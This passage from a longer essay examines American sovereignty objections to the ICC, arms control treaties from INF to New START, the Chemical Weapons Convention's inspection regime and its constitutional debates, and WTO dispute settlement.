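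But the ICC decides whether a national investigation was genuine. Lodge and Connally had objected to this kind of power, which lets an international body set its own limits. In the Afghanistan case, the judges authorised an investigation even though the Justice Department had examined CIA interrogations and closed its inquiry in 2012 without charging anyone. A careful American government would probably have little to fear from Article 17, but someone who thinks only Americans may judge American soldiers will not accept a rule that lets the court make the final decision.

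Some of the administration's claims go well beyond this disagreement. Bellinger calls the ICC seriously flawed, but notes that it had taken no public action against the United States in more than six years when Rubio announced his campaign. Just Security suggests that activists may have provoked the campaign by asking the court to examine American strikes in the Caribbean and urging Iran and Cuba to accept its jurisdiction. Such requests do not start an investigation, and both governments would be unlikely to accept jurisdiction that exposed their own officials to prosecution.

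Washington has also supported the court when it pursued other countries' nationals. In March 2005 the Bush administration abstained and let the Security Council refer the atrocities in Darfur, in western Sudan, to the ICC, although Sudan was not a member. This case fits the American position fairly well, despite critics' charge of a double standard, because Sudan had accepted the Security Council's authority by joining the UN and the United States could have vetoed the referral. The resolution also exempted nationals of other non-members who took part in UN or African Union operations in Sudan, which protected Americans on those missions from ICC prosecution.

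Ukraine is a much more serious problem for the American argument. Russia is not an ICC member and could veto any Security Council referral. The court's claim over Russians therefore depends on the crimes having been committed in Ukraine, which had accepted its jurisdiction before joining. The United States rejects this territorial rule for its own soldiers. Yet in 2022 Rubio, then a senator, co-sponsored a resolution that praised the ICC as a tribunal seeking "to uphold the rule of law" and urged its member states to request an investigation of Russia. The Biden administration later gave the court evidence and welcomed its arrest warrant for Putin.

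American officials have tried to reconcile these positions by saying that the United States investigates its own soldiers and Russia does not. This may be true, but it supports applying Article 17 properly rather than excluding every national of a non-member. A government that wanted to keep the stricter rule could support only cases referred by the Security Council, as Clinton's negotiators first proposed in Rome, but it would then have to accept that the ICC could not try Putin.

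## Arms treaties that conservatives accepted and refused

American conservatives who distrust foreign judges have sometimes accepted foreign inspectors. From 1988 to 2001, Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored the gates of a missile plant in Utah under a treaty that Ronald Reagan signed and nearly every Republican senator supported. Republicans later voted for several more nuclear treaties with Russia, but they defeated a treaty banning nuclear tests and opposed one on arms exports.

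### Soviet inspectors in Utah

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of about 300 to 3,400 miles. It also let each country keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, around the clock, for up to 13 years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals, and the Soviets went to a plant in Magna, near Salt Lake City, where the Hercules Corporation had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile.

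The United States had more to learn from this arrangement because Votkinsk was still assembling the SS-25, a missile that the treaty allowed. Its first stage looked like the banned SS-20's. American inspectors could scan the railcars that left the plant and look inside a missile canister eight times a year. Magna had already stopped making Pershing motors, and the United States opened it to inspection because the Soviets expected equal treatment.

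The Soviet inspectors could patrol the fence, measure departing vehicles and look inside any large enough to carry the first stage of a Pershing. They could not enter the plant. Americans escorted them throughout, which the general in charge said was "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more". The Federation of American Scientists notes that Hercules was a private company and that 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the site each week. But Hercules was also a defence contractor, so the government could win its cooperation more easily than that of an ordinary business.

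The first team arrived on 2 July 1988 to a public welcome at the airport, and its leader put off the first shift until after Independence Day. Monitoring at Magna ended on 31 May 2001, when the inspection rights expired, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from DTRA, the American defence agency that ran the inspections.

### Why conservatives voted for the INF Treaty

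Many conservatives attacked the treaty at first. Time's *An Offer They Can Refuse* reported that one activist called Reagan "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda", and that Al Gore, then running for the Democratic presidential nomination, complained that five of the six Republican candidates refused to support the treaty. In the Senate, Gordon Humphrey of New Hampshire argued that it would give up missiles that deterred a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Jesse Helms of North Carolina claimed that Gorbachev had no authority to sign it because he was an official of the Communist Party, not the government. Neither senator's argument was an objection to Soviet inspectors in Utah.

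Supporters of the INF Treaty saw its inspections as a reason to vote yes. Reagan said that his conservative critics were ignorant of the advances in verification. Ericson (1988), writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, advised senators in *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty* on how to attach conditions. He thought they might want to define more tightly a clause that let a country cancel an inspection because of circumstances beyond its control. He worried that the Soviets might read the clause too broadly and keep American inspectors out.

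The terms also favoured the United States, which had to destroy about 867 missiles while the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,752. Reagan was also a Republican, and Bob Dole, the party's leader in the Senate, told the holdouts they had a duty to their president to "move this along", according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Move This Along,’ Dole Urges GOP Holdouts on INF Treaty*.

On 27 May 1988 the Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5, with four Republicans and one Democrat against. The most disputed condition concerned the Senate's power relative to the president rather than foreign control. It said that a president could not change the Senate's interpretation of the treaty without the Senate's approval. Democrats wanted it because Reagan's administration had tried to reinterpret the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to allow tests of missile defences. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate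 Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* reported that twenty Republicans backed the condition, although Reagan doubted that it was constitutional.

### The strategic arms treaties

The Senate went on to approve four treaties limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia.

| Treaty | Date of vote | For–against | President | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 1 October 1992 | 93–6 | George H. W. Bush | Former Soviet republics must take on the Soviet Union's obligations |
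| START II | 26 January 1996 | 87–4 | Bill Clinton | Steps to take if Russia broke the terms |
| Moscow Treaty | 6 March 2003 | 95–0 | George W. Bush | Annual reports on progress and on aid to secure Russian weapons |
| New START | 22 December 2010 | 71–26 | Barack Obama | Commitments on missile defence, modernisation and talks about Russia's short-range weapons |

A few conservative Republicans tried to block START I with a filibuster, which the Senate voted 87 to 6 to end, the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Clears Way to START Approval* reported. The treaty let Moscow monitor a second Utah plant, in Promontory, but Moscow never used that right before it lapsed in 2001. START II never took effect, because Russia ratified it late and with conditions, then abandoned it after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

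The unanimous vote on the Moscow Treaty is little evidence of attitudes to inspection, because the treaty had no inspection rules of its own. George W. Bush's officials said the absence of such rules showed that the United States trusted Russia as it trusted Britain. Critics, including many Democrats, called the treaty a sort of gentleman's agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves U.S.-Russian Treaty to Cut Some Nuclear Weapons*.

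New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and let each country's officials carry out inspections in the other. All 26 senators who voted against it were Republicans, and 13 Republicans voted for it. Jon Kyl of Arizona, who led the opposition, said the Senate had too little time to study the treaty. He also argued that it ignored Russia's larger stock of short-range weapons, did too little to ensure that the United States could modernise its arsenal, and might restrict missile defence. He won a White House commitment to spend $85 billion on modernisation over ten years, and Obama promised in writing to go ahead with missile defences in Europe. Kyl still voted no, The Washington Times (2010) reported, but these promises may have helped win over some of the 13 Republicans who voted yes.

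One condition on New START addressed Rabkin's worry about treaty bodies that create new obligations. The treaty set up a commission of American and Russian officials to settle practical problems. The Senate's resolution required the president to consult leading senators before the commission considered certain changes, to discuss whether a change was really an amendment that needed the Senate's consent (Congressional Record, *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation*, 2010). The risk was small, since the commission could do nothing without American agreement.

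New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Inspections had stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, because Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year while Russia and the United States negotiated, but Donald Trump declined and called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The Monitor is published by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports arms control.

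On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement included no limits on weapons or steps towards them. In December the association's director wrote that no negotiations were under way with Russia or China.

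### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which Clinton signed in September 1996, would prohibit all nuclear explosions and create an organisation in Vienna with its own monitoring network and inspectors. The Senate rejected it 48–51 on 13 October 1999, with only four Republicans voting in favour. It was the only security treaty besides the Treaty of Versailles that the Senate had rejected in the twentieth century, according to Bunn and Rhinelander in *Senate CTBT Rejection Not The End*.

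Kyl (2000), in *Why the Senate Rejected the CTBT and the Implications of its Demise*, gave four main reasons for the result:

- *Reliability.* About a third of the American weapon designs fielded since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to fix problems found after deployment. Kyl thought that computer models and laboratory experiments could never fully replace such tests.
- *Verification.* A country could hide small tests, and it could put up to 50 square kilometres off limits to inspectors.
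- *Proliferation.* A state could build a simple bomb without testing it, as the United States had done with the one it dropped on Hiroshima.
- *Enforcement.* Governments rarely punished violations of arms treaties, usually because they had other diplomatic business with the violator.

The first reason would also apply to a test ban that Congress passed on its own, so it isn't a sovereignty objection. Kyl came closer to one when he said that the United States "must be able to act unilaterally in its own best interests". That is the freedom of action objection, but the treaty limited American freedom less than he implied. The United States had stopped testing in 1992, and the treaty let any member withdraw on six months' notice if its supreme interests were at stake. Senators were therefore refusing a promise that a later president would find embarrassing to break.

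Supporters of the test ban treaty blamed partisanship and haste. Republican leaders had scheduled the vote at short notice, and 62 senators from both parties signed a letter asking for a delay. Kyl replied that three committees had heard more than 30 witnesses, and that the Senate had debated it longer than START I, START II and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe combined.

Richard Lugar's vote against the test ban treaty is the best evidence that the treaty's content mattered. The Indiana senator was among the Senate's strongest Republican supporters of arms control and had backed the chemical weapons treaty two years earlier, but he thought the test ban was not "of the same caliber" as earlier agreements. Bolton (1999) cited Lugar in a newspaper article a week after the vote, arguing that the treaty's opponents did not necessarily reject multilateral arms control in principle. Bolton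 had his own reasons for making this argument, but Lugar's record supports it.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

The objections to the Arms Trade Treaty came more from gun owners than from defence experts. The treaty sets common rules for international sales of conventional weapons, from warships, tanks and combat aircraft to rifles and pistols. A member must refuse an export if it knows the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases, it must assess the risk that the weapons would contribute to serious abuses, and refuse if that risk is overriding.

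The treaty does not regulate who may own a gun inside a country. Its preamble reaffirms each state's right to control weapons "exclusively within its territory" under its own legal or constitutional system. American law already required licences for arms exports, so joining would have changed little at home.

The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, objected mainly to the treaty's record-keeping provisions. Article 12 requires members to keep records of their arms exports for at least ten years. It also encourages them to record imported weapons and, "as appropriate", their end users. The NRA feared that an American who bought an imported rifle would count as an end user, and that the government would build a list of gun owners and share it with the UN.

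That reading stretches the text, which only encourages members to keep records of imports and has no provision for reporting individual buyers. Congress had also banned a federal registry of most firearms in 1986. The American Bar Association had campaigned for the Bricker Amendment sixty years earlier, but its human rights centre found the treaty consistent with the Second Amendment. The NRA's worry was more reasonable as a political prediction, because a future administration that wanted a registry could cite the treaty in its favour, although it would still need Congress to change the law.

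The Senate opposed the UN Arms Trade Treaty before the text was finished. On 23 March 2013 it voted 53–46 for a budget amendment, sponsored by James Inhofe of Oklahoma, against joining the treaty. The amendment was not binding, but its supporters, including eight Democrats, far outnumbered the 34 senators needed to block ratification. Ten days later the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with the United States in favour. Secretary of State John Kerry signed it on 25 September, and the next month 50 senators wrote to President Obama to say they would oppose ratification. Congress also barred spending to carry out the treaty unless the Senate approved it. Obama sent it to the Senate in December 2016, a month before he left office, and the Senate has never voted on it.

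On 26 April 2019 Trump told the NRA's annual meeting in Indianapolis that he was withdrawing the US signature from the Arms Trade Treaty, and he signed a request on stage for the Senate to return the treaty. He promised never to let "foreign bureaucrats" trample on Second Amendment rights. That July his administration notified the UN that the United States did not intend to join, using the same procedure as Bolton's 2002 letter about the International Criminal Court.

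The administration's other complaint was that Russia and China, both major arms exporters, had stayed out. This was a stronger argument than the one about gun owners, because strict American rules could send buyers to those countries instead. It weakened somewhat in 2020, when China joined.

Joe Biden never reversed the 2019 notice or asked the Senate to approve the treaty. His officials attended its conferences and said they were reviewing American policy towards it. In February 2023 he adopted a stricter arms export policy, under which the United States would not approve a transfer if the weapons would more likely than not be used in serious violations of international law. This brought American policy closer to the treaty, but the next president could drop the new policy because Biden had adopted it on his own authority.

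### What separates the two groups

Kyl had offered an explanation for this pattern on 23 April 1997, in a speech against the chemical weapons treaty (Congressional Record, 1997). He praised INF, START I and START II as "very specific treaties" that had done some good, but said multilateral treaties were "more difficult to make work". He argued that law-abiding countries would comply and the rest would cheat or refuse to join. He compared such treaties to fighting crime by signing an agreement with the criminals.

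His reasons concerned membership, verification and enforcement. But the treaties he praised also had other features that a sovereigntist would like. Each dealt with a single rival and imposed reciprocal duties. The inspectors worked for the two governments, no international organisation had authority over them, and a Republican president had signed all three. The nuclear treaties with Moscow shared most of these features, so we cannot tell from the votes on those treaties which features mattered.

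The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, is limited evidence that even Kyl would accept some multilateral treaties. In May 1997, three weeks after Kyl's speech, the Senate approved a revision of it by 100 votes to 0. The treaty had 30 members, but their own governments carried out the inspections and no permanent organisation ran them. The evidence is limited because most of the other members were NATO allies or former Soviet satellites and republics, and the main bargain was still with Moscow.

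Provisions for international inspectors do not always stop the Senate from approving a treaty either. The Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty, which included an international inspectorate, the day after Kyl spoke against it.

A treaty can also pass without a Republican in the White House. Clinton was president when the Senate approved START II and the European revision, although his Republican predecessor had signed START II. But the president's party may still have affected how many Republicans voted yes. New START resembled START I in its basic design, yet two-thirds of the Republicans who voted opposed it. Possible reasons are that Obama was a Democrat, that the Soviet threat had gone, that the Senate had become more partisan, and that Republicans now had a missile defence programme to protect. The votes are not enough to establish how much each of these mattered. A better test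 would have been a Republican president asking the Senate to approve an arms treaty that created a new international inspectorate, but none did so between 1987 and 2010.

The two refusals are also hard to interpret. The test ban had many members, created a new organisation and was backed by a Democratic president, but it also threatened nuclear testing, which many senators considered essential to deterrence. The Arms Trade Treaty had no international inspectors, and its small secretariat mainly collects reports and helps members. It still met fierce opposition because an organised group of voters thought it threatened their gun rights.

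Since 2018 Republicans have also become less attached to treaties with a single rival. Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019 because Russia had deployed a missile that violated it, and he complained that China was free to build such missiles without limit. Briefly's *Washington Seeks New Path On Nuclear Arms As Last Cold War* (2026) reported that after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". Trump has been less strict, though, and said in January 2026 that he would make a deal with Russia alone. Kyl's preference for bilateral treaties made sense while Moscow was the only nuclear rival that mattered, but as China's arsenal grows, a treaty that leaves China out is open to the unequal burden objection.

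## The Chemical Weapons Convention and foreign inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in January 1993, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, to check that members comply. The treaty lets international inspectors walk through ordinary private factories, read their records and take samples, whereas the Soviet inspectors in Utah had to stay outside the buildings of a single defence contractor. Conservative lawyers argued that the convention's inspections would violate the American Constitution. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 with 28 conditions.

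### How the inspections work

Many civilian chemical companies could make a chemical weapon, whereas governments build long-range missiles in a few large plants. Yoo noted in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* that mustard gas requires only a vat and two common industrial chemicals, and that a 1,600-square-foot laboratory could produce a hundred tons of chemical weapons in a year. The treaty therefore covers civilian industry as well as armies. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had visited a few licensed American nuclear plants since the 1980s, but no international inspectorate had ever had access to ordinary American industry. A congressional research office estimated that more than 10,000 American sites could qualify for inspection.

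Routine inspections check plants that a government has declared to the OPCW. The treaty sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules, with past weapons such as nerve agents in Schedule 1. It also covers many other organic chemicals. The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, chooses which plants to visit. In *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), the Department of Justice told senators that no plant outside Schedule 1 would receive more than two routine inspections a year.

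Any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site on the other's territory, declared or not, if it gives its reasons. The OPCW's Executive Council of 41 member governments can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of them vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope. The inspected country may protect unrelated secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment or limiting inspectors to a sample of rooms that they pick.

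The United States' 1984 draft of the treaty was tougher and would have allowed challenge inspections with almost no limits. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* criticised President George H. W. Bush for later dropping the demand for access "any time, anywhere". That rule would have opened secret American sites as well as Soviet ones.

### The Fourth Amendment argument

Under the Fourth Amendment, the government usually needs a judge's warrant before it can search private property. Courts make an exception for closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a police search of a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant. The Court held that such searches require a substantial public interest in regulating the industry, a need to search without warrants, and, in place of a warrant, a law that makes owners aware they will be inspected and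 limits what officials may do.

John Yoo testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1996, as did Roger Pilon, who ran the constitutional studies centre at the libertarian Cato Institute. Yoo broke the *Burger* ruling into five tests, and Pilon agreed that the treaty appeared to fail three of them for private industry. They concentrated on the need for a substitute for a warrant, arguing that the treaty set no enforceable criteria for choosing sites and that the Secretariat would pick some plants at random. Pilon also disliked the *Burger* exception itself, because he thought it let agencies avoid proving to a judge that they had grounds for a particular search.

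A government arms control lawyer, writing under a pseudonym in the Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996), doubted that the exception applied to chemical companies. The Environmental Protection Agency needs a warrant to enter a chemical plant that refuses it access, so the industry is probably not "closely regulated" in the legal sense. A challenge inspection could also take place at a business that has nothing to do with chemicals.

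The Justice Department replied that the government would not need to rely on the exception. Most companies would consent, and a search with consent needs no warrant. If the owner of a declared plant refused, the government would ask for an administrative warrant, which requires proof that the inspection follows reasonable standards but no evidence that the company has broken the law. An undeclared site might require a criminal warrant, based on probable cause to believe that someone there had violated the treaty or the law. Without that evidence, the inspection might not go ahead. The department said the United States would still comply with the treaty, which lets a country take account of "any constitutional obligations" about searches when it grants access.

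This was a good answer to the *Burger* argument, provided the government sought warrants. The bill then before Congress made them optional, so the critics had reason to want a firmer promise.

### Foreign officials and federal power

Yoo thought the treaty had a deeper problem with the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which sets out how the government must choose "Officers of the United States". In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court applied the clause to anyone "exercising significant authority" under federal law. Yoo argued that the inspectors fitted this description in testimony published in the Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* (1997). Only a federal law would let them enter a factory without the owner's consent. Under that law, they would decide which American sites to search and then search them, although no American official could dismiss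 them.

This is a precise version of the complaint that foreigners would govern Americans who cannot vote them out. Yoo said he was not relying on "vague concerns about American sovereignty". He pointed out that a lower court had treated tax inspectors as officers, and that an attorney general had said army chaplains were officers too.

The Justice Department answered that the clause applied only to people who already held federal jobs. Yoo replied that, on that reading, Congress could have avoided the ruling in *Buckley*, which concerned the Federal Election Commission, by giving the commission's powers to a private campaign group like Common Cause. That is a strong reply, but he may have exaggerated how much power the inspectors had. They report to the OPCW and cannot arrest, fine or prosecute anyone, although American prosecutors might act on the inspectors' findings.

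Yoo suggested several solutions. American officials could handle the samples and documents while the foreign inspectors watched and advised. Each search could require approval from a judge with real power to refuse it. Companies could agree by contract to admit inspectors, or the government could promise not to use the inspectors' findings in criminal cases. He warned that voluntary agreements would not help with a challenge inspection if the owner had refused to sign such an agreement.

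### Pilon's dilemma

Pilon thought such repairs would defeat the treaty's purpose. If an American judge could refuse an inspection, other countries could claim the same right, and inspectors would lose access to the places where cheating was most likely. If nobody could refuse, Americans would lose their constitutional protection. He concluded that there was "no way out of this dilemma".

The law professor Barry Kellman and Edward Tanzman had proposed a solution in a 1994 paper that Pilon quoted at length. Kellman expected judges to be more tolerant of searches meant mainly to verify a treaty rather than to punish anyone. Tanzman suggested that Congress forbid courts to stop an inspection in advance and let companies sue for damages afterwards if the inspectors had violated their rights.

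Pilon asked whether the government could also restrict people's speech or religion as long as it compensated them. The comparison is a little unfair, because victims of illegal police searches often have to sue afterwards too. But a judge has usually approved the police's reasons before an ordinary search, and a right to damages does not replace that check.

A better reply to Pilon is that the inspection system can still work if some searches are refused. The treaty allows for constitutional limits, and a country that gives inspectors less than full access must try to show in other ways that it is complying. Other members would also consider a refusal when judging whether the country was complying. The Fourth Amendment protects private owners, so the government could not use it to keep inspectors out of its own arsenals. But requiring warrants does make it harder to inspect undeclared private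 sites where the evidence is thin. A dictatorship could also claim constitutional obligations and order its judges to agree.

Opponents also argued that even full access would not catch a country determined to cheat. In his speech on 23 April 1997, printed in the Congressional Record, Senator Jon Kyl quoted a 1993 intelligence estimate that a country could use delays and managed access to hide a small weapons programme from challenge inspectors. He added that nine of the fourteen countries suspected of having chemical weapons had not signed the treaty.

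### The conditions and the vote

The Clinton administration planned a Senate vote for September 1996 but called it off because the treaty did not have enough support. Bob Dole, by then the Republican candidate for president, had come out against it. Early the next year, White House officials, a group of Republican senators chosen by majority leader Trent Lott, and the two senior members of the Foreign Relations Committee, Jesse Helms and Joe Biden, spent about 60 hours negotiating conditions.

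The treaty forbids reservations, so the negotiators wrote conditions that bound the president at home instead. The main ones answered most of the usual sovereignty objections:

| Condition | Objection it addressed |
|---|---|
| Warrants for inspections that an owner refuses | Foreign inspectors |
| No samples sent to laboratories abroad | Foreign inspectors |
| Nothing in the treaty requires an action the Constitution prohibits | Constitutional supremacy |
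| The Senate must consent to every amendment to the treaty | Supranational body |
| American payments to the OPCW capped at $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation | Funding |
| Allies confirm that they will keep their controls on chemical exports | Unequal burden |

Negotiators settled the warrant question only on 17 April, a week before the vote. Under Condition 28, if the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government "will first obtain a criminal search warrant based upon probable cause". If the owner refuses a routine inspection of a declared plant, the government must get an administrative warrant from a federal magistrate judge. This met the Fourth Amendment objection almost completely, but it only partly met Yoo's other objection. An American judge would now approve contested searches, but foreign inspectors would still carry them out.

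Five conditions remained in dispute, and the Senate removed all of them on 24 April. One would have kept the United States out of the treaty until Russia ratified it, and another until countries including Iraq and North Korea did. A third would have required the president to reject every inspector from certain countries, including China and state sponsors of terrorism. The treaty already let the United States refuse individual inspectors.

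Lott was still undecided that day. He worried that Iran might obtain technology through two articles of the treaty that encouraged members to trade in chemicals and help one another defend against chemical attack. Clinton wrote to him promising to consider withdrawing from the treaty if other countries abused these articles in ways that endangered American security. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997) reprints the letter. Lott then announced his support, a day after Dole had reversed his own position. The Senate approved the treaty 74 to 26, with 29 Republicans and all 45 Democrats in favour.

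The Democratic senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan compared the vote with the defeat of the League of Nations. In a speech in the Congressional Record (1997), he said that Woodrow Wilson could have had his treaty in 1919 with "a modicum of concessions", whereas Clinton had accepted 28 of the 33 conditions the Republicans wanted. The comparison is fair, but Clinton had other advantages. Tucker's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that Congress had ordered the destruction of much of the American chemical stockpile in 1985, and that Bush had promised in 1991 to give up chemical weapons entirely once a treaty took effect. The treaty therefore required the United States to give up very little that it wanted to keep, unlike the nuclear test ban.

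Chemical manufacturers also supported the treaty. If the United States had stayed out, members would have restricted trade with it in some chemicals, which could have cost the industry as much as $600 million in sales. The companies that foreign inspectors would visit therefore asked senators to let the inspectors in. It is hard to imagine the Senate approving the treaty if those companies had campaigned against it, as gun owners later did against the Arms Trade Treaty.

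### The 1998 law and its exemptions

Congress passed the law implementing the treaty in October 1998 as part of a huge spending bill, and prosecutors later used that law against Carol Anne Bond. It requires the government to seek the owner's consent before an inspection and, if the owner refuses, to get the warrants described in Condition 28. An FBI agent must accompany each inspection team, but officials from the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cannot. Their exclusion reassured companies that an arms inspection would not turn into a search for other violations.

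The law also lets owners sue the United States if an OPCW inspector takes their property, including trade secrets. Yoo had warned that owners would have no remedy, because the inspectors had legal immunity and did not work for the federal government. Congress thus adopted something like the damages Tanzman had suggested, but in addition to warrants rather than in place of them.

Other provisions are much harder to reconcile with the treaty. The law lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The treaty gives no member such a right, so a president who used this power would probably put the United States in breach. The law also repeats the Senate's ban on sending samples abroad. The OPCW normally has disputed samples tested by approved laboratories in more than one country. A government that suspected the United States might not trust results from American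 laboratories alone.

These exemptions created the same reciprocity problem as the Connally reservation, because the United States could hardly object if a country it suspected of cheating claimed them too. Arms control specialists warned that other members would copy the exemptions, and they usually cite India's restrictions on samples as an example. No president is known to have used the power to refuse an inspection.

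### The record since ratification

The United States did not submit its main industry declarations until 2000, about three years late, because Congress was slow to pass the law and the Commerce Department then had to write regulations. Inspectors were already visiting chemical plants in Europe and Japan, and those governments complained that their companies faced a burden that American companies had escaped. Inspections of American commercial plants began in May 2000.

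Routine visits have since become common, and the Commerce Department sends officials to help companies prepare and to escort the inspectors. The OPCW also monitored the destruction of the American stockpile. The United States missed the final deadline of April 2012, which Koplow (2013) treated as a violation of the treaty, and finished destroying the stockpile in July 2023. The Supreme Court has never ruled on Yoo's or Pilon's argument against the inspections.

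No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments were reluctant to accuse another country in case inspectors found nothing, and they could raise suspicions privately or ask for other kinds of investigation. Even when Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, other members relied on special fact-finding teams instead. The American record is therefore good evidence that routine inspections can work under the Constitution, but nobody knows how a judge would handle a request for a criminal warrant based on another government's accusation.

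After the constitutional arguments failed in 1997, the Cato Institute used them again to oppose adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty that had no inspectors. In 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected a proposed inspection agreement for that treaty, saying that it would not catch cheats and would put defence research and commercial secrets at risk. This time much of the affected industry opposed inspections, because drug companies feared losing valuable research.

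### The nuclear safeguards exclusion

The IAEA accepted a security exemption in its agreements with the United States. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires most members to accept inspections to verify that they are not building nuclear weapons, but it exempts five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States. Washington volunteered to open its civilian nuclear plants anyway, partly because West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would put their industries at a commercial disadvantage. The resulting agreement took effect in 1980 and excluded activities of direct national security significance.

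In 1998 the United States signed an additional protocol to give the IAEA more information and access to more places. The Senate approved it in 2004, and it took effect in 2009 after Congress passed a law to implement it. The protocol has a similar national security exclusion, which lets the United States exclude any activity of direct national security significance, and related places and information. The United States decides for itself what qualifies.

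The exclusion in the US agreement with the IAEA is at least as broad as the president's power to refuse chemical inspections, but using it would not break the agreement, because the IAEA accepted it as part of the text. It also does little damage to the agency's work, since the United States is known to have nuclear weapons and inspectors are not trying to show that it has none. The same exclusion in a ban on chemical weapons would let every member close the sites where inspectors were most likely to find such weapons.

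## The World Trade Organization and investor-state arbitration

Most senators who opposed arms treaties on sovereignty grounds were Republicans, but in trade, some of the loudest warnings about sovereignty came from unions, environmentalists and consumer groups. They joined conservatives in attacking the World Trade Organization (WTO), where governments bring cases against each other. They also attacked investor-state arbitration, in which a foreign company sues a government before private arbitrators instead of a court.

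### The end of the loser's veto

From 1948 the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) set the main rules for world trade. A government could complain to a panel of experts, but the panel's ruling took effect only if every member, including the loser, accepted it. In *GATT Vote*, a speech he gave as Senate Republican leader, Dole (1994) complained that the Europeans had repeatedly refused to comply with rulings on soybeans and that Japan had "thumbed its nose" at the system over beef.

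The agreement that 111 governments signed in April 1994 created the WTO and reversed this rule. A ruling now takes effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. As Hudec explains in *New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure*, a complaining government also gained an automatic right to a hearing, either side could appeal, and the winner could impose trade sanctions if the loser did not comply. These sanctions are usually extra tariffs on the loser's exports.

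The United States had asked for most of these changes to dispute settlement. It had won more GATT cases than it had lost, and President Clinton noted that Congress had made a more effective dispute settlement system its first objective for the talks. But other countries gained the same power to enforce rulings against the United States.

### Opposition from left and right

The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the opponents included the conservative commentator Pat Buchanan, the Texas billionaire Ross Perot and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Perot's ally Pat Choate warned that a foreign body would have the right to hear challenges to any American law. In *WTO*, Nader described a joint press conference with Buchanan and objected that the world's largest economy would have "just one vote and no veto".

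Phyllis Schlafly summed up the conservative position in the title of her essay *World Trade Yes World Government No*. She recalled that President Truman and senators had blocked an earlier International Trade Organization because they thought it would diminish American sovereignty.

Dole took the risk of bad WTO rulings seriously, because he thought the organization's judges had no tradition of restraint, but he called the worry about lost sovereignty "a red herring". He quoted Robert Bork, later a critic of chemical weapons inspections, who had pointed out that Congress could override any international obligation with a later statute.

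Ernest Hollings, a Democrat from the textile state of South Carolina, had a good reply to the reassurance that the United States could ignore rulings. If it could, he said in the Congressional Record's *Uruguay Round Agreements Act* (1994), Japan could too, and the agreement would not open Japanese markets. Supporters, he said, "cannot have it both ways". They could answer that sanctions put pressure on both countries, but they would then be admitting that the United States would not be entirely free to ignore a ruling.

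### Dole's commission and the votes

Dole's support was crucial, and on 23 November 1994 he announced a deal with the Clinton administration. A commission of federal appeals judges would review every WTO ruling against the United States and decide whether the WTO had exceeded its authority. If the commission found three times that it had, Congress would vote on whether to leave the WTO.

The Senate Committee on Finance's *World Trade Organization (WTO) Dispute Settlement Review Commission Act* (1996) is the printed record of a May 1995 hearing on Dole's bill to set up the commission. Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa said at the hearing that the deal had allowed a number of senators to vote yes. The federal judiciary's policy-making body opposed giving the work to five sitting judges. It said the courts could not spare them and questioned whether the Constitution let judges do a job that did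 not involve deciding cases. Alan Holmer, a former trade official, supported the commission but warned that it must apply the rules as governments had negotiated them, not as American industries or Congress preferred to read them.

Congress never created the commission. Dole had accepted a promise of later legislation, and by the time that legislation came up, the United States had already joined the WTO. The Senate's conditions on the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, took effect with the treaty itself.

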